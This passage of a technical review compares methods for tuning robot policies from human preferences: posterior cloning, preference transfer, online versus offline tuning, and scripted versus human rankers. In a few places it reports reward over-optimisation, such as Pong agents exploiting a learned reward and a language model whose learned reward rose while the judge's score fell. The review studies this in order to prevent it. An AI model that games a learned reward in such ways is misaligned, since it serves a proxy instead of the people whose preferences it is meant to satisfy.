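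The filter in this test kept successes and discarded failures, so it is equivalent to a ranker who cares only about success. The test doesn't show whether the same holds for preferences about style. Sun and colleagues also found that the advantage of early versions was limited, since much earlier ones, with clearly lower success rates, performed better only on some tasks and with a large tuning budget.

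Wagenmaker and colleagues give a theoretical reason why standard cloning can lose useful behaviour. In a problem with few states, the clone's probability of taking an action in a state is the fraction of times the demonstrator took it there. If the demonstrator passed through a rarely visited state four times and happened to turn left each time, the clone never turns right there, even if the demonstrator sometimes would have. They prove that, with too few demonstrations, there are problems in which such gaps leave the clone unable to match the demonstrator about half the time, and no amount of tuning on the clone's own runs can fix this.

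Their remedy, posterior behavioural cloning, accounts for uncertainty about the demonstrator. In its simplest form, it gives an action the probability

(times taken + 1) / (visits to the state + number of actions),

and mixes this with the ordinary clone. With five possible actions and four visits, an action that the demonstrator never took gets 1/9. After 400 visits, it gets 1/405. The policy therefore varies where the data are thin and stays precise where they are plentiful. Adding equal noise everywhere would also fill the gaps, but it would spoil movements that the clone already knows well.

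For robots, the method trains several networks on resampled demonstrations and adds more noise to the training actions where the networks disagree. Wagenmaker and colleagues then ran each policy 1,000 times, learned from the successes and failures which actions work, and used that to choose the best of several sampled actions.

| Task | Standard cloning | Equal noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
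|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Can | 70.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Square | 44.8% | 48.1% | 52.4% |

Posterior cloning beat standard cloning on all three tasks, though equal noise did best on Can. *TMRL* (2026) reports still wider coverage from smoothing the information that the policy conditions its actions on during pretraining. In a maze and a cube-moving task, the resulting policies succeeded more often on unseen tasks than standard or posterior clones did.

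Posterior cloning would not help much with the owner's preference for 35 cm. It recovers behaviour that the demonstrator might have shown but didn't. After hundreds of demonstrations at 15 cm, the method has little uncertainty about the habit and reduces the variation around it. To prepare for owners with different tastes, engineers would do better to collect deliberately varied demonstrations, as in the wider of Rho and colleagues' two sets.

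### Preferences from earlier tasks

Pretraining can also supply knowledge about preferences. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected human comparisons on some tasks, then trained a policy for a new task without collecting any for it.

The method first learns to summarise each segment of behaviour as a short list of numbers. It represents a comparison by the difference between the two segments' lists, which might reflect that the first segment approached its target more directly. As the policy practises the new task, the method pairs new segments and matches these pairs to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. It uses optimal transport to find the matching that best preserves how similar the pairs in each group are to one another. Each new pair is labelled by a weighted vote of the old pairs it matches. If 70% of the weight comes from pairs whose first segment won, the new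 pair's first segment wins too. The label counts for less if the vote is close or if the new pair is unlike anything in the earlier tasks.

These labels then train a reward model, which also starts from the earlier tasks, and the policy learns to maximise that model's reward. The transfer therefore narrows down the reward function, whereas BRIDGE narrows down the policy itself.

Graduate students and staff gave 100 comparisons for each earlier task, and most experiments used two or three such tasks. Across five random seeds, the new policies matched or beat policies trained on the new task's true reward, or on comparisons that a program made from it. When the earlier tasks involved a different robot, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier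 transfer method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 and 1 of 10 attempts, respectively.

Another baseline got the same earlier labels plus 100 comparisons on the new task and still did poorly. It is a weak baseline here because it was designed for about 10,000 labels spread over ten tasks.

Whether PrefO2O reduces the total number of labels depends on how often the owner reuses them. Labelling three earlier tasks takes 300 comparisons. If each new task would otherwise need 100, the totals are equal after three new tasks, and each later task saves 100 comparisons. An owner who had already labelled the earlier tasks for their own sake saves comparisons from the first new task. Using a single earlier task often worked too, which would reduce the initial labelling to 100 comparisons, but results were generally better with several and depended on how closely the tasks were related.

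The tests also measured task success or true reward, not whether the robot suited a particular person. Wang and colleagues found that the transferred preferences tracked progress towards the object most strongly, then directness of path, and smoothness only weakly. Nearly everyone wants a robot to approach the object it should pick up, but an unusual preference, such as carrying bowls high, would have to appear in the earlier comparisons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about entirely new aspects of behaviour remain an open problem.

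A related method in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) transfers preferences about where to grasp an object or how to pass an obstacle. It learns from preference-labelled demonstrations rather than rankings, then labels the demonstrations for a new task itself. In simulation, it recognised the preference correctly 96.4% of the time. After tuning on the new task, the policy followed the requested preference 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, which had weakened control that the policy already had. Task success was nearly equal (89.2% and 88.0%). The method reduces the need for labels but does not extend what the robot can do, because the new demonstrations must already contain the desired behaviour.

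Without questions on the new task, nobody would notice if an old preference no longer applied, either. An owner who used to reward speed may want the soup carried slowly, and the transferred labels would then favour the wrong runs. A few comparisons on the new task would provide a check. Random labels would match the owner's answers in at least nine of ten comparisons only about 1% of the time, so that level of agreement is unlikely to be luck.

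## Online and offline tuning with equal access to data

Online tuning takes time because it requires running the robot again and collecting new rankings. If the owner already has recordings with preferences attached, online tuning is worth the extra time only if it works sufficiently better than offline tuning on those recordings. A fair comparison gives both methods equal access to data, but equal access can mean at least three things.

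### Three kinds of equal access

- With equal trajectories, both methods use the same number of trajectories from the target task.
- With equal labels, the ranker gives both methods the same number of answers of the same kind.
- With identical data, both methods learn from the very same trajectories with the very same labels.

Suppose the arm carries the bowl 40 times for each of two methods. If one method gets four rankings of ten runs and the other gets only one, they have the same number of trajectories but different numbers of labels. The tests of PrefPI against FDPP had the reverse problem, since both methods got labels for the same number of runs but FDPP made about twice as many runs. The data can differ even when both counts match. For example, an offline method could learn from 40 runs of the starting policy, and an online method from ten runs of each of four successive versions,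 with each method getting four rankings. This comparison matters most to an owner, because the work is the same and only the behaviour differs.

Identical data implies the other two kinds of equality if it covers everything the methods use, but researchers often match only the labelled data. For example, DPO and a reward model can learn from the same 40 ranked runs, but the policy then trains against the reward model for perhaps thousands more runs.

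| Comparison | Equal trajectories | Equal labels | Identical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 runs with four rankings, or with one | yes | no | no |
| 50 ranked runs for each method, plus 50 practice runs for one | no | yes | no |
| 40 ranked runs of the starting policy, or ten from each of four versions | yes | yes | no |
| The same 40 ranked runs for DPO and for a reward model with practice | no | yes | labelled runs only |
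| The same ranked runs, in the original order or shuffled | yes | yes | yes |

Giving the online and offline policies identical data is the strictest way to compare them, but it leaves out the main attraction of online tuning, which is that the policy's own progress determines which behaviour the ranker sees. The comparison can only show whether a policy learns more from its own behaviour than another policy learns from the same recordings.

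### Prompt tuning on stored and on fresh runs

To compare the offline and online versions of their prompt tuning with equal numbers of trajectories, Hu and colleagues gave all offline methods the same number of samples from the target task and limited the online version to about as many new trajectories. Over the four task families, they reported an average of 450.3 for the offline version, though its four published scores average 450.6, and 449.9 for the online version. On the three D4RL robots, the offline version averaged 63.1 and the online version 62.8.

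The gap between online and offline tuning was no larger than the spread over three seeds on any of the seven tasks. On Ant-dir, for example, the offline version led by 1.7 points. If the published spreads are standard deviations and the seeds are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this lead runs from −8.5 to 11.9 points. Tuning added only 6 to 8 points on this task, so a difference as large as the whole benefit of tuning could have gone undetected.

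Researchers control how much data each version can access, so they have to establish that access was equal by counting trajectories and labels. Hu and colleagues take the similar scores as confirmation of equal access, but if similar scores were the test, no fair comparison could ever find that one method was better.

The scores may be similar for other reasons. Full fine-tuning also averaged 450.0, so there may have been little left to gain on these tasks. The starting prompt also mattered more than the quality of the stored data. As Hu and colleagues increased the number of stored samples, performance dipped at some point in all four task families, which they attribute to bad samples, so a version with twice as much data could easily have scored the same.

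The published settings don't show that online and offline tuning used the same number of trajectories either. They allow up to 5,120 draws from the recordings for offline tuning (20 iterations of eight batches of 32), compared with 300 or 3,000 episodes for online tuning.

Even a clear difference in scores would have been hard to interpret, because the offline version ranked prompts by imitation loss and the online version ranked them by return. An online win could have come from the fresh runs or from the better signal. Hu and colleagues could not easily have avoided this, because the stored runs came from another agent and give no direct evidence of the return that a new prompt would earn. Ranking prompts by preference requires running the policy with each of them. An offline method that learns from preferences needs another way to connect the stored answers to the policy, such as a reward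 model or DPO.

### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues kept the number of labels about the same and varied when they collected them. In their normal procedure for the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. The rest were spread throughout training at a falling rate, which had halved after the first two million time steps. In the test version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and the policy then trained against a reward model that received no new labels. A program provided the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,000 or more for each Atari game.

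The policy kept producing new behaviour in both versions, so the comparison tests the effect of new labels rather than new runs. Without later labels, the policy performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour moves away from that in the labelled clips, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point. Early comparisons can therefore teach the reward model that missing the ball is bad, but they include few winning shots. Once the player returns every ball, the learned reward may give it no reason to do anything else. A single comparison between a rally and a winning shot would then add information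 that hundreds of early clips lacked.

The bowl policy could fail in the same way. If the owner ranks 40 runs between 13 and 17 cm and always places higher runs above lower ones, the reward model will probably give greater heights higher scores without limit. It has no data from 35 cm, where the soup may spill. The normal procedure corrects such errors because later questions are about the policy's later behaviour. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new answers carried enough weight.

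This test probably overstates the need for fresh labels when tuning a pretrained policy. The agents started from random weights, so their behaviour changed greatly, whereas a competent Pong player would have won some points in the first clips. FDPP collected all the labels for its reward model from a human annotator before tuning began, and the tuned Push-T policy still followed the preference.

### Coverage

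Language-model researchers can make better-controlled comparisons because generating a new response takes seconds and online and offline tuning can use the same loss function. The models in their 2024 studies are long outdated, but the theory and experimental designs are still useful.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed which behaviour the stored data have to include. They measure this by the largest ratio between the probabilities that a policy π and the pretrained policy π_ref give to any response y:

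C = max π(y) / π_ref(y).

Global coverage means that C stays below some limit for every policy, so the pretrained policy must produce every possible response with at least some minimum probability. Local coverage requires C to stay below a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the pretrained one. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty.

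The bowl example from the derivation of DPO shows why. The pretrained policy took the low path in 90% of its runs and the high path in 10%, and the best tuned policy took them in 55% and 45%. DPO's loss depends only on

log(π(high)/0.10) − log(π(low)/0.90),

which is 2 for that policy. Now halve both probabilities, to 27.5% and 22.5%. The difference is still 2, so the loss is the same, but half of the runs now take some third path, perhaps straight through the jar. No stored pair contains that path, so the loss does not penalise it. Song and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the rewards implied by the policy are almost exactly right for all the behaviour in the data, and some probability still escapes to behaviour outside it.

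Reinforcement learning prevents this by computing the KL penalty on the policy's own fresh responses, so a policy that takes the third path incurs a large penalty. If the learned reward lies between −R and R, the tuned policy's divergence is at most 2R/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most of order C√ε, where C is the local constant and ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the stored behaviour. DPO has a bound of the same form, but with the global C, which is never smaller than the local one and may be far larger.

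In this theory, the new responses do not have to be labelled. Song and colleagues used this in HyPO, a method that applies DPO to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The tuned models also stayed closer to their starting points, with KL divergences 40% and 29% lower than under DPO. These results show that new responses can help even if nobody ranks them, although PPO with a learned reward model still achieved higher win rates.

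### The same data in a different order

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline tuning using the same data. A language model with 11 billion parameters labelled stored pairs of responses for four tasks, in place of human rankers. The offline method trained a policy directly on these pairs. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then ranked new pairs from the policy as it changed. Both methods used the same loss, which is related to DPO's.

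At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so a more thorough search of settings does not explain the online method's advantage.

Tang, Guo and colleagues then saved every pair the online method had generated, with its label, and trained a new copy of the starting policy on this record. In the original order, the copy would go through the same updates as the online policy and end up the same, so they shuffled the record. On most tasks, the copy trained on the shuffled record did hardly better than the ordinary offline method. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond a certain point performance fell sharply.

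The order of the pairs probably matters because a pair is most useful when the policy might currently produce both responses. Training on it then directly changes what the policy does next. After shuffling, an early version of the policy may be training on responses that only a late version would give.

The same explanation fits another of their tests, in which both responses in each stored pair came from the final online policy. The responses were much better than the starting policy's, but offline tuning on them improved the policy only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. With a loss of this kind, ranked recordings of a far more skilful robot may therefore help an owner less than ranked recordings of their own robot.

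There were exceptions. The shuffled record worked almost as well as online tuning on a chat task, and matched it when the policy imitated the preferred response of each pair. When the policy had 16 times as many parameters, the shuffled record came much closer to online tuning on two of three tasks. The imitation result is particularly relevant to robots, because filtered imitation and PrefPI both learn by copying preferred runs. For such methods, the behaviour in the data may matter more than the order in which the policy learns from it.

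### Who scores the fresh responses

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* that online tuning can also do much worse than offline tuning. They used a large reward model as the judge whose preferences the policies should satisfy, and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters in three ways, all with the same loss. The table shows how often the judge preferred the tuned model's response to the starting model's.

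| Tuning | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, on stored responses scored by the judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online, with the judge scoring fresh responses | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, with a reward model learned from the stored preferences | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online tuning beat offline tuning by more than eight points when the judge scored the fresh responses. When a learned reward model scored them, it lost by 13 and 24 points and barely improved on the starting model. The learned reward kept rising during training while the judge's score fell. Yang, Hu and colleagues consider the same over-optimisation a main obstacle to learning from few preferences on stored robot data, although ten queries were enough for some of their tasks.

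The first and last rows use preferences from the same stored data, so they compare fresh behaviour without fresh labels against no fresh data. In this comparison, fresh behaviour made the results worse. In the middle row, the judge also scores the new responses, and fresh behaviour improves the results. However, Sun, Zhang and colleagues do not report matching the number of responses that the judge scored, so some of the advantage may come from having more labels.

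The last row seems to contradict Tang, Guo and colleagues, whose online method also relied on a model trained on stored labels but still beat offline tuning. This is possibly because their judge and their learned preference model belonged to the same family of language models, which may have made the judge easier to imitate, though neither study tested this. Together, the two studies suggest that new behaviour without new labels is useful only to the extent that the reward model is accurate on that behaviour.

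Repeated rounds of offline tuning narrowed the gap with online tuning. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tuned the larger model offline, used the tuned model to generate new responses, had the judge score them, and tuned again. Performance improved in every round. They recommend this procedure over continuous online tuning for developers with enough human labellers. It closely resembles the batched form of online tuning that is practical on a robot.

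### From language models to robots

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. A different token early in the response changes all the later states, so the shift that caused trouble in Pong also occurs in language models. This makes results from language models relevant to control.

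The effect of order also has a precedent in reinforcement learning. Tang, Guo and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 2021 study by Ostrovski and colleagues, who gave two agents the same loss and the same stream of data. The agent whose actions produced the data did better than the one that only learned from it. The effect probably also holds for preferences in control, but this is not certain because those agents learned from numerical rewards.

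The coverage condition is harder to apply to robots than to language models. Song and colleagues treat a whole response as one action. This is reasonable for text, where adding a token to a sentence always has the same result, but a robot that lifts a bowl once may drop it when it repeats the same actions. The robot's recordings must therefore also cover the ways the environment can respond. Coverage also gets harder as runs get longer, because the ratio between the tuned and pretrained policies' probabilities multiplies over the steps. If the tuned policy is 10% more likely than the pretrained one to take each action in a run of 100 steps, the whole run becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. Text has the same problem, but language-model datasets contain tens of thousands of labelled pairs, while a robot's owner may have only 40 runs.

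The language-model studies are no guide to the effort of collecting new behaviour on a robot. Their online methods can generate as many responses as they need, so the comparisons with identical stored labels don't equalize the number of trajectories. On a physical arm, somebody has to put the bowl back after each run. The studies therefore offer some guidance to an owner who has little time for ranking but whose robot can practise unattended, and much less to one who is limited mainly by the runs themselves. PrefPI's tests with matched budgets don't settle this either, because every method in them got fresh labels on its own new runs.

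### New questions about simulated runs

An owner who cannot run the robot again can still ask the ranker new questions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, Sim-OPRL, that uses the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then simulates runs in this model, asks the ranker to compare them, and fits a reward model to the answers. The ranker can therefore compare behaviour that may be close to the best, even if no recording shows a complete run of it.

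The learned model may be wrong where there are few recordings, so the method handles uncertainty in two opposite ways. When it chooses questions, it is optimistic and considers any policy that might turn out to be the best. When it chooses the final policy, it is pessimistic and maximises

predicted reward − uncertainty about the reward − uncertainty about the environment.

Suppose a 25 cm path has a predicted reward of 5 but a total uncertainty of 3, because no recording went that high. A 17 cm path has a predicted reward of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The method subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted reward, so it picks the 17 cm path, which scores 3.5 compared with 2 for the 25 cm path.

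Pace and colleagues prove a bound much like OPRIDE's for the simpler approach of comparing stored runs. Under this bound, more answers cannot make up for having too few stored runs, so at some point an owner gains more from recording new runs than from asking more questions. The bound is also looser if the stored runs cover the best policy poorly.

In experiments, Sim-OPRL needed fewer preferences than a method that queried stored runs, and a method that could also act in the real environment did better still. The first result fits the idea that which behaviour is labelled matters even when the number of real trajectories stays the same. But Sim-OPRL works only if the ranker can judge a simulated run. A person would need a convincing video of the bowl, and producing one from a few recordings is much harder than predicting a few joint positions.

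### Stored preferences as a starting point

If the robot can run again, stored preferences can reduce the number of new questions. BRIDGE, by Macuglia and colleagues, starts from stored demonstrations. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, start from stored comparisons instead. Their algorithm, PSPL, turns these into a probability distribution over possible reward functions and over the ways the environment might work. Each round then has four steps:

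1. Draw two guesses about the reward and the environment from the distribution.
2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run both policies once and ask the ranker which run was better.
4. Update the distribution.

If the stored answers already show that the owner likes high paths, both guesses will usually include this preference, and the two runs will differ in something still unsettled, such as speed. New questions therefore tend to be about the preferences that the old answers leave most uncertain.

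After K rounds, the final policy's expected shortfall is at most of order

√(δ × S²AH³ / K),

leaving out logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of a run, and δ bounds the probability that the stored comparisons point to a poor policy. Since δ and K appear as a ratio, stored data that reduce δ from 0.5 to 0.05 are worth a tenfold increase in the number of new rounds. With a reliable ranker, δ falls exponentially as the number of stored comparisons grows.

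Agnihotri and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, with a simulated ranker. They varied how consistent the ranker's choices were and how accurate its estimate of the true reward was. Final policies improved with more stored comparisons and with a better ranker. Even a mediocre ranker's answers helped considerably when there were enough of them. The algorithm has to know or estimate how good the ranker was, which may be difficult with old labels from unknown people.

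PSPL also beat DPO and a related offline method on both problems, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that finding the best policy requires online tuning. But PSPL adds new trajectories and labels to the stored ones, so it had more data than the offline methods. The result supports adding fresh data to stored data when the owner can get both, though it doesn't show that 100 fresh comparisons help more than another 100 stored ones.

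### Separating fresh behaviour from fresh labels

None of these studies varies fresh behaviour and fresh labels separately while holding the numbers of trajectories and labels fixed. An experiment with the bowl policy could do this with four versions, each starting with 200 runs of the pretrained policy and adding five rounds of 40 runs. The ranker would give each version 20 rankings of ten runs. The versions would differ only in the source of the later runs and the timing of the rankings.

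| Version | Source of the later 200 runs | Runs that the ranker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stored runs, early labels | pretrained policy | the first 200, before tuning |
| Stored runs, late labels | pretrained policy | the later 200, round by round |
| Fresh runs, early labels | current policy | the first 200, before tuning |
| Fresh runs, fresh labels | current policy | the later 200, round by round |

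A reward model fitted to the answers so far would rank the remaining runs. After every round, each version would update its policy in the same way, for example by imitating the best runs. At the end, the ranker would compare runs from the final policies without knowing which version produced each run.

With early labels, the difference between fresh and stored runs would measure the value of new behaviour that nobody ranks. With fresh runs, the difference between fresh and early labels would measure the value of asking for rankings again. The two versions with stored runs should perform about equally, because all their runs come from the same policy. If they didn't, the timing of the rankings would have its own effect, which the researchers would have to subtract.

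If early labels worked as well as fresh ones, the owner could rank 200 runs in one sitting and leave the robot to practise. If a policy trained on early labels started to exploit its reward model, as in Pong, the owner would need to come back between rounds to rank new runs.

A fifth version could test the effect of order by training a new copy of the pretrained policy on all the runs and labels from the version with fresh runs and fresh labels, in shuffled order. If the copy did just as well, the benefit would come from what the data contain, and owners of similar robots could share their recordings. If it did worse, each robot would need to learn from its own runs.

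Three repetitions (seeds) of each version would be too few. The researchers would need about 17 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the spread between repetitions, or about six to detect a difference twice as large. With six repetitions each, the four main versions would take 9,600 runs and 480 rankings. At one minute per run, the runs would occupy a real arm for 160 hours, so it makes sense to start in a simulator.

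## Simulated rankers and human rankers

Testing the four versions of the bowl policy six times each would take 480 rankings of ten runs. Sorting ten runs takes at least 22 comparisons, so a person making 900 comparisons an hour, the pace in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, would need about 12 hours. A program that reads the simulator's reward needs a fraction of a second. Programs did the ranking in most of the experiments described so far, so it matters how closely their rankings resemble a person's.

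### How a scripted oracle works

A scripted oracle adds up the simulator's reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the higher total. To rank 15 runs, it sorts their totals. Its answers are free, immediate and the same every time, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. The same reward can score the finished policy, whereas nobody has access to a real person's reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, divides the return of each tuned policy by the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

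*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the scripted oracle a compromise, because relying on a predefined reward undermines the purpose of learning from preferences. A scripted oracle also makes ranking look easier than it is for people. A program can order 15 runs without a mistake, distinguish detours that differ by a fifth of a millimetre, and apply the same standard to the thousandth pair as to the first. It can also use quantities that no viewer can see. For example, the usual rewards for simulated walking penalise large joint torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque isn't visible in a video.

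Tu and colleagues give an example of a pair that a program can rank but a person can't. In two failed attempts to press a button, one arm drifts upwards with large movements and the other moves back and to the left with small ones. A person could compare their smoothness or their distance from the button, but would struggle to say which attempt is better.

The rule that people prefer whichever segment collects more reward may also be wrong. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt it and consider regret instead, which is roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Suppose the reward grows as the bowl gets closer to the stove. In one segment, the arm starts beside the stove and carries the bowl away. In another, it starts across the table and heads straight for the stove. The first segment may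 collect more reward, but the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

### Models of imperfect rankers

B-Pref includes programs that imitate human failings. They build on the probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β × R(A)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))), with R(A) = Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ × (reward at step t of A),

where H is the number of steps in the segment. With β = 1 and γ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A very large β gives a ranker that never errs, and β = 0 gives a coin toss. If γ is below 1, later steps count more, as if the ranker had half forgotten the start of the clip. The benchmark changes one property of the perfect ranker at a time.

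| Ranker | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | follows the probability above | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | gives the wrong answer at random | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | gives more weight to later steps | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | declines if both segments are poor | both below 10% of the policy's average |
| Allowing ties | answers "equal" if the totals are close | gap below 10% of the policy's average |

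With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the random and mistaken rankers. Softening the labels, so that no answer counted as certain, barely helped. On the four-legged robot, however, skipped queries and ties worked better than a perfect answer to every query. One likely reason is that a forced choice between two nearly equal segments trains the reward model to give them different rewards, while a tie trains it to give them similar ones. An owner should therefore have a button for "about the same".

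Near-ties also make it harder to choose which pairs to ask about. On the same robot, picking pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked better than picking at random, although the ranker called more of those pairs equal. A simulated ranker handles near-ties as easily as any other pair, but a person may take longer over them and make more mistakes.

Random mistakes are also the easiest kind to tolerate. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) point out that earlier work mostly assumed errors unrelated to what the ranker observes. Tang and colleagues made that assumption when they tested ZO-RankSGD with noise. Li and colleagues define errors that depend on features of the runs, on how similar two runs are, or on how narrow the margin is. If the camera angle makes the bowl look farther from the jar than it is, the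 owner will misjudge every close pass in the same direction, and more answers won't correct the error.

### Human and scripted labels at the same count

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted rankers directly. Their contractors read one or two sentences about each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer scripted answers. The researchers suggest that the human answers fell short because of labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace that concentrated the labels on a few stages of training.

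Human labellers differed from the program in more than accuracy. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives an untrained policy little guidance. Human labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the true score with a similar algorithm. The four-legged ant also did better with human labels, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer upright postures. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

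These comparisons are statistically weak because each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average three or five runs. One of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short.

A physical robot usually has no reward that a program can read, so later studies compare different kinds of human labels. In Torne and colleagues' experiments with a real arm, people compared 239 to 325 pairs of runs per task on several criteria. For putting toast on a plate, they made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, under 41 differently worded criteria. The researchers also collected 1,492 overall preferences, each on a different pair, to check whether the number of labels explained the benefit of using separate criteria. The policy trained on the overall preferences succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 70% for the policy trained on separate criteria.

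| Human labels | Average success over four tasks |
|---|---|
| One overall preference per pair, same number of pairs | 33% |
| One overall preference per pair, three to six times as many pairs | 34% |
| Several criteria per pair | 75% |

Additional overall preferences made almost no difference, so a scripted oracle with one reward may misrepresent what limits learning from people. An answer about one criterion took a little over half as long as an overall preference, so asking about five criteria for one pair takes about as long as 2.7 overall comparisons.

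The human annotators changed their criteria as the policies improved. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened at all. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment. A reward model that combines early and late human answers into a single score could therefore receive contradictory labels. A scripted oracle would have kept the same criteria throughout.

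### How well people agree

In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six people compared runs of two robot policies without knowing which was which. Each judged 20 scenes for a pushing task and 20 for a task of pouring or turning objects over. All six preferred the same policy in most scenes, but they often disagreed about individual scenes. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for the other task. A kappa of 0.45 would mean that two raters agreed about 73% of the time if raters had chosen each policy equally often, but the actual figure is higher because they all favored the same policy.

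People agree more when they judge success. Two annotators in *PROVE* (2026), the first of whom followed a fixed rubric, gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 1,000 robot runs. But an owner who asked about success instead of preference to get more consistent answers would lose information. In 11% of the real-robot comparisons in *RoboArena* (2025), the evaluator's preference did not match their own scores for partial success. One evaluator saw two policies come equally close to solving a task but preferred the one that moved more decisively, because the other had got there by chance after several attempts.

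Researchers can screen out careless raters when a question has a correct answer. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) starts with ten pairs whose answers are known and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than eight right. A rater who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, but one who is right 75% of the time still passes about half the time. This test can't measure how consistent someone's personal taste is, which would require the owner to answer some of the same questions again later.

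Labelling is also much slower outside short simulator clips. For the long robot tasks in *ARM* (2026), five annotators labelled 250 samples per eight-hour shift, or about one every two minutes, when choosing from only three labels, and 100 when marking where each subtask began and ended.

### Exoskeletons and very small budgets

Fatigue matters most when the ranker has to wear the robot, as with an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that assists the wearer's joints. A few adjustable numbers set the timing and strength of its assistance, and users can judge a setting only after trying it.

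In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), participants compared 12 pairs of settings while walking on a treadmill. The researchers used a pilot study to choose the number and timing of the comparisons, so that participants would not tire or forget the first setting before judging the second. After a rest, participants did another round of comparisons to validate the result.

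Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, set six parameters for each of five people, using 20 comparisons per person. Their method fits a smooth utility function to the answers and proposes new pairs mainly from the region that looks promising. By the counting argument, 20 comparisons can distinguish about ten levels of each parameter. Liu and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy in validation. They also report that the tuned device reduced the energy used in walking by about 15% compared with walking unassisted. A standard setting might also have helped, so this result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from personal tuning.

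If preferences change gradually with walking speed, answers at one speed can help at another. Baek, Park and Kim (2026) tested this in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, using recorded answers from nine adults. They allowed five exposures (settings the user had to try) for each walking speed or lifting condition. Sharing answers between similar conditions raised the average correlation between the estimates and each person's full preference map from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. Matching these results by learning each condition separately would have taken an estimated 59% more exposures for the ankle and 20% more for the elbow. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates worse.

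These studies are encouraging for anyone tuning a robot with 20 comparisons, but the engineers had already reduced the problem to a few meaningful numbers. Twenty comparisons would provide only about a ninth of a bit for each of the 180 numbers in the ant's prompt.

### How many runs a person can rank

No one in these human studies had to rank 15 runs, as Hu and colleagues' program did. For a rough estimate of the errors to expect, suppose the runs' utilities are evenly spaced between 0 and 4 and the owner ranks according to the Plackett-Luce model. The table compares one ranking of 15 runs with three rankings of five, each covering the same range of quality.

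| | Three rankings of 5 | One ranking of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs watched | 15 | 15 |
| Comparisons needed to sort them, at least | 21 | 41 |
| Implied pairs | 30 | 105 |
| Pairs in the right order | 85% | 78% |
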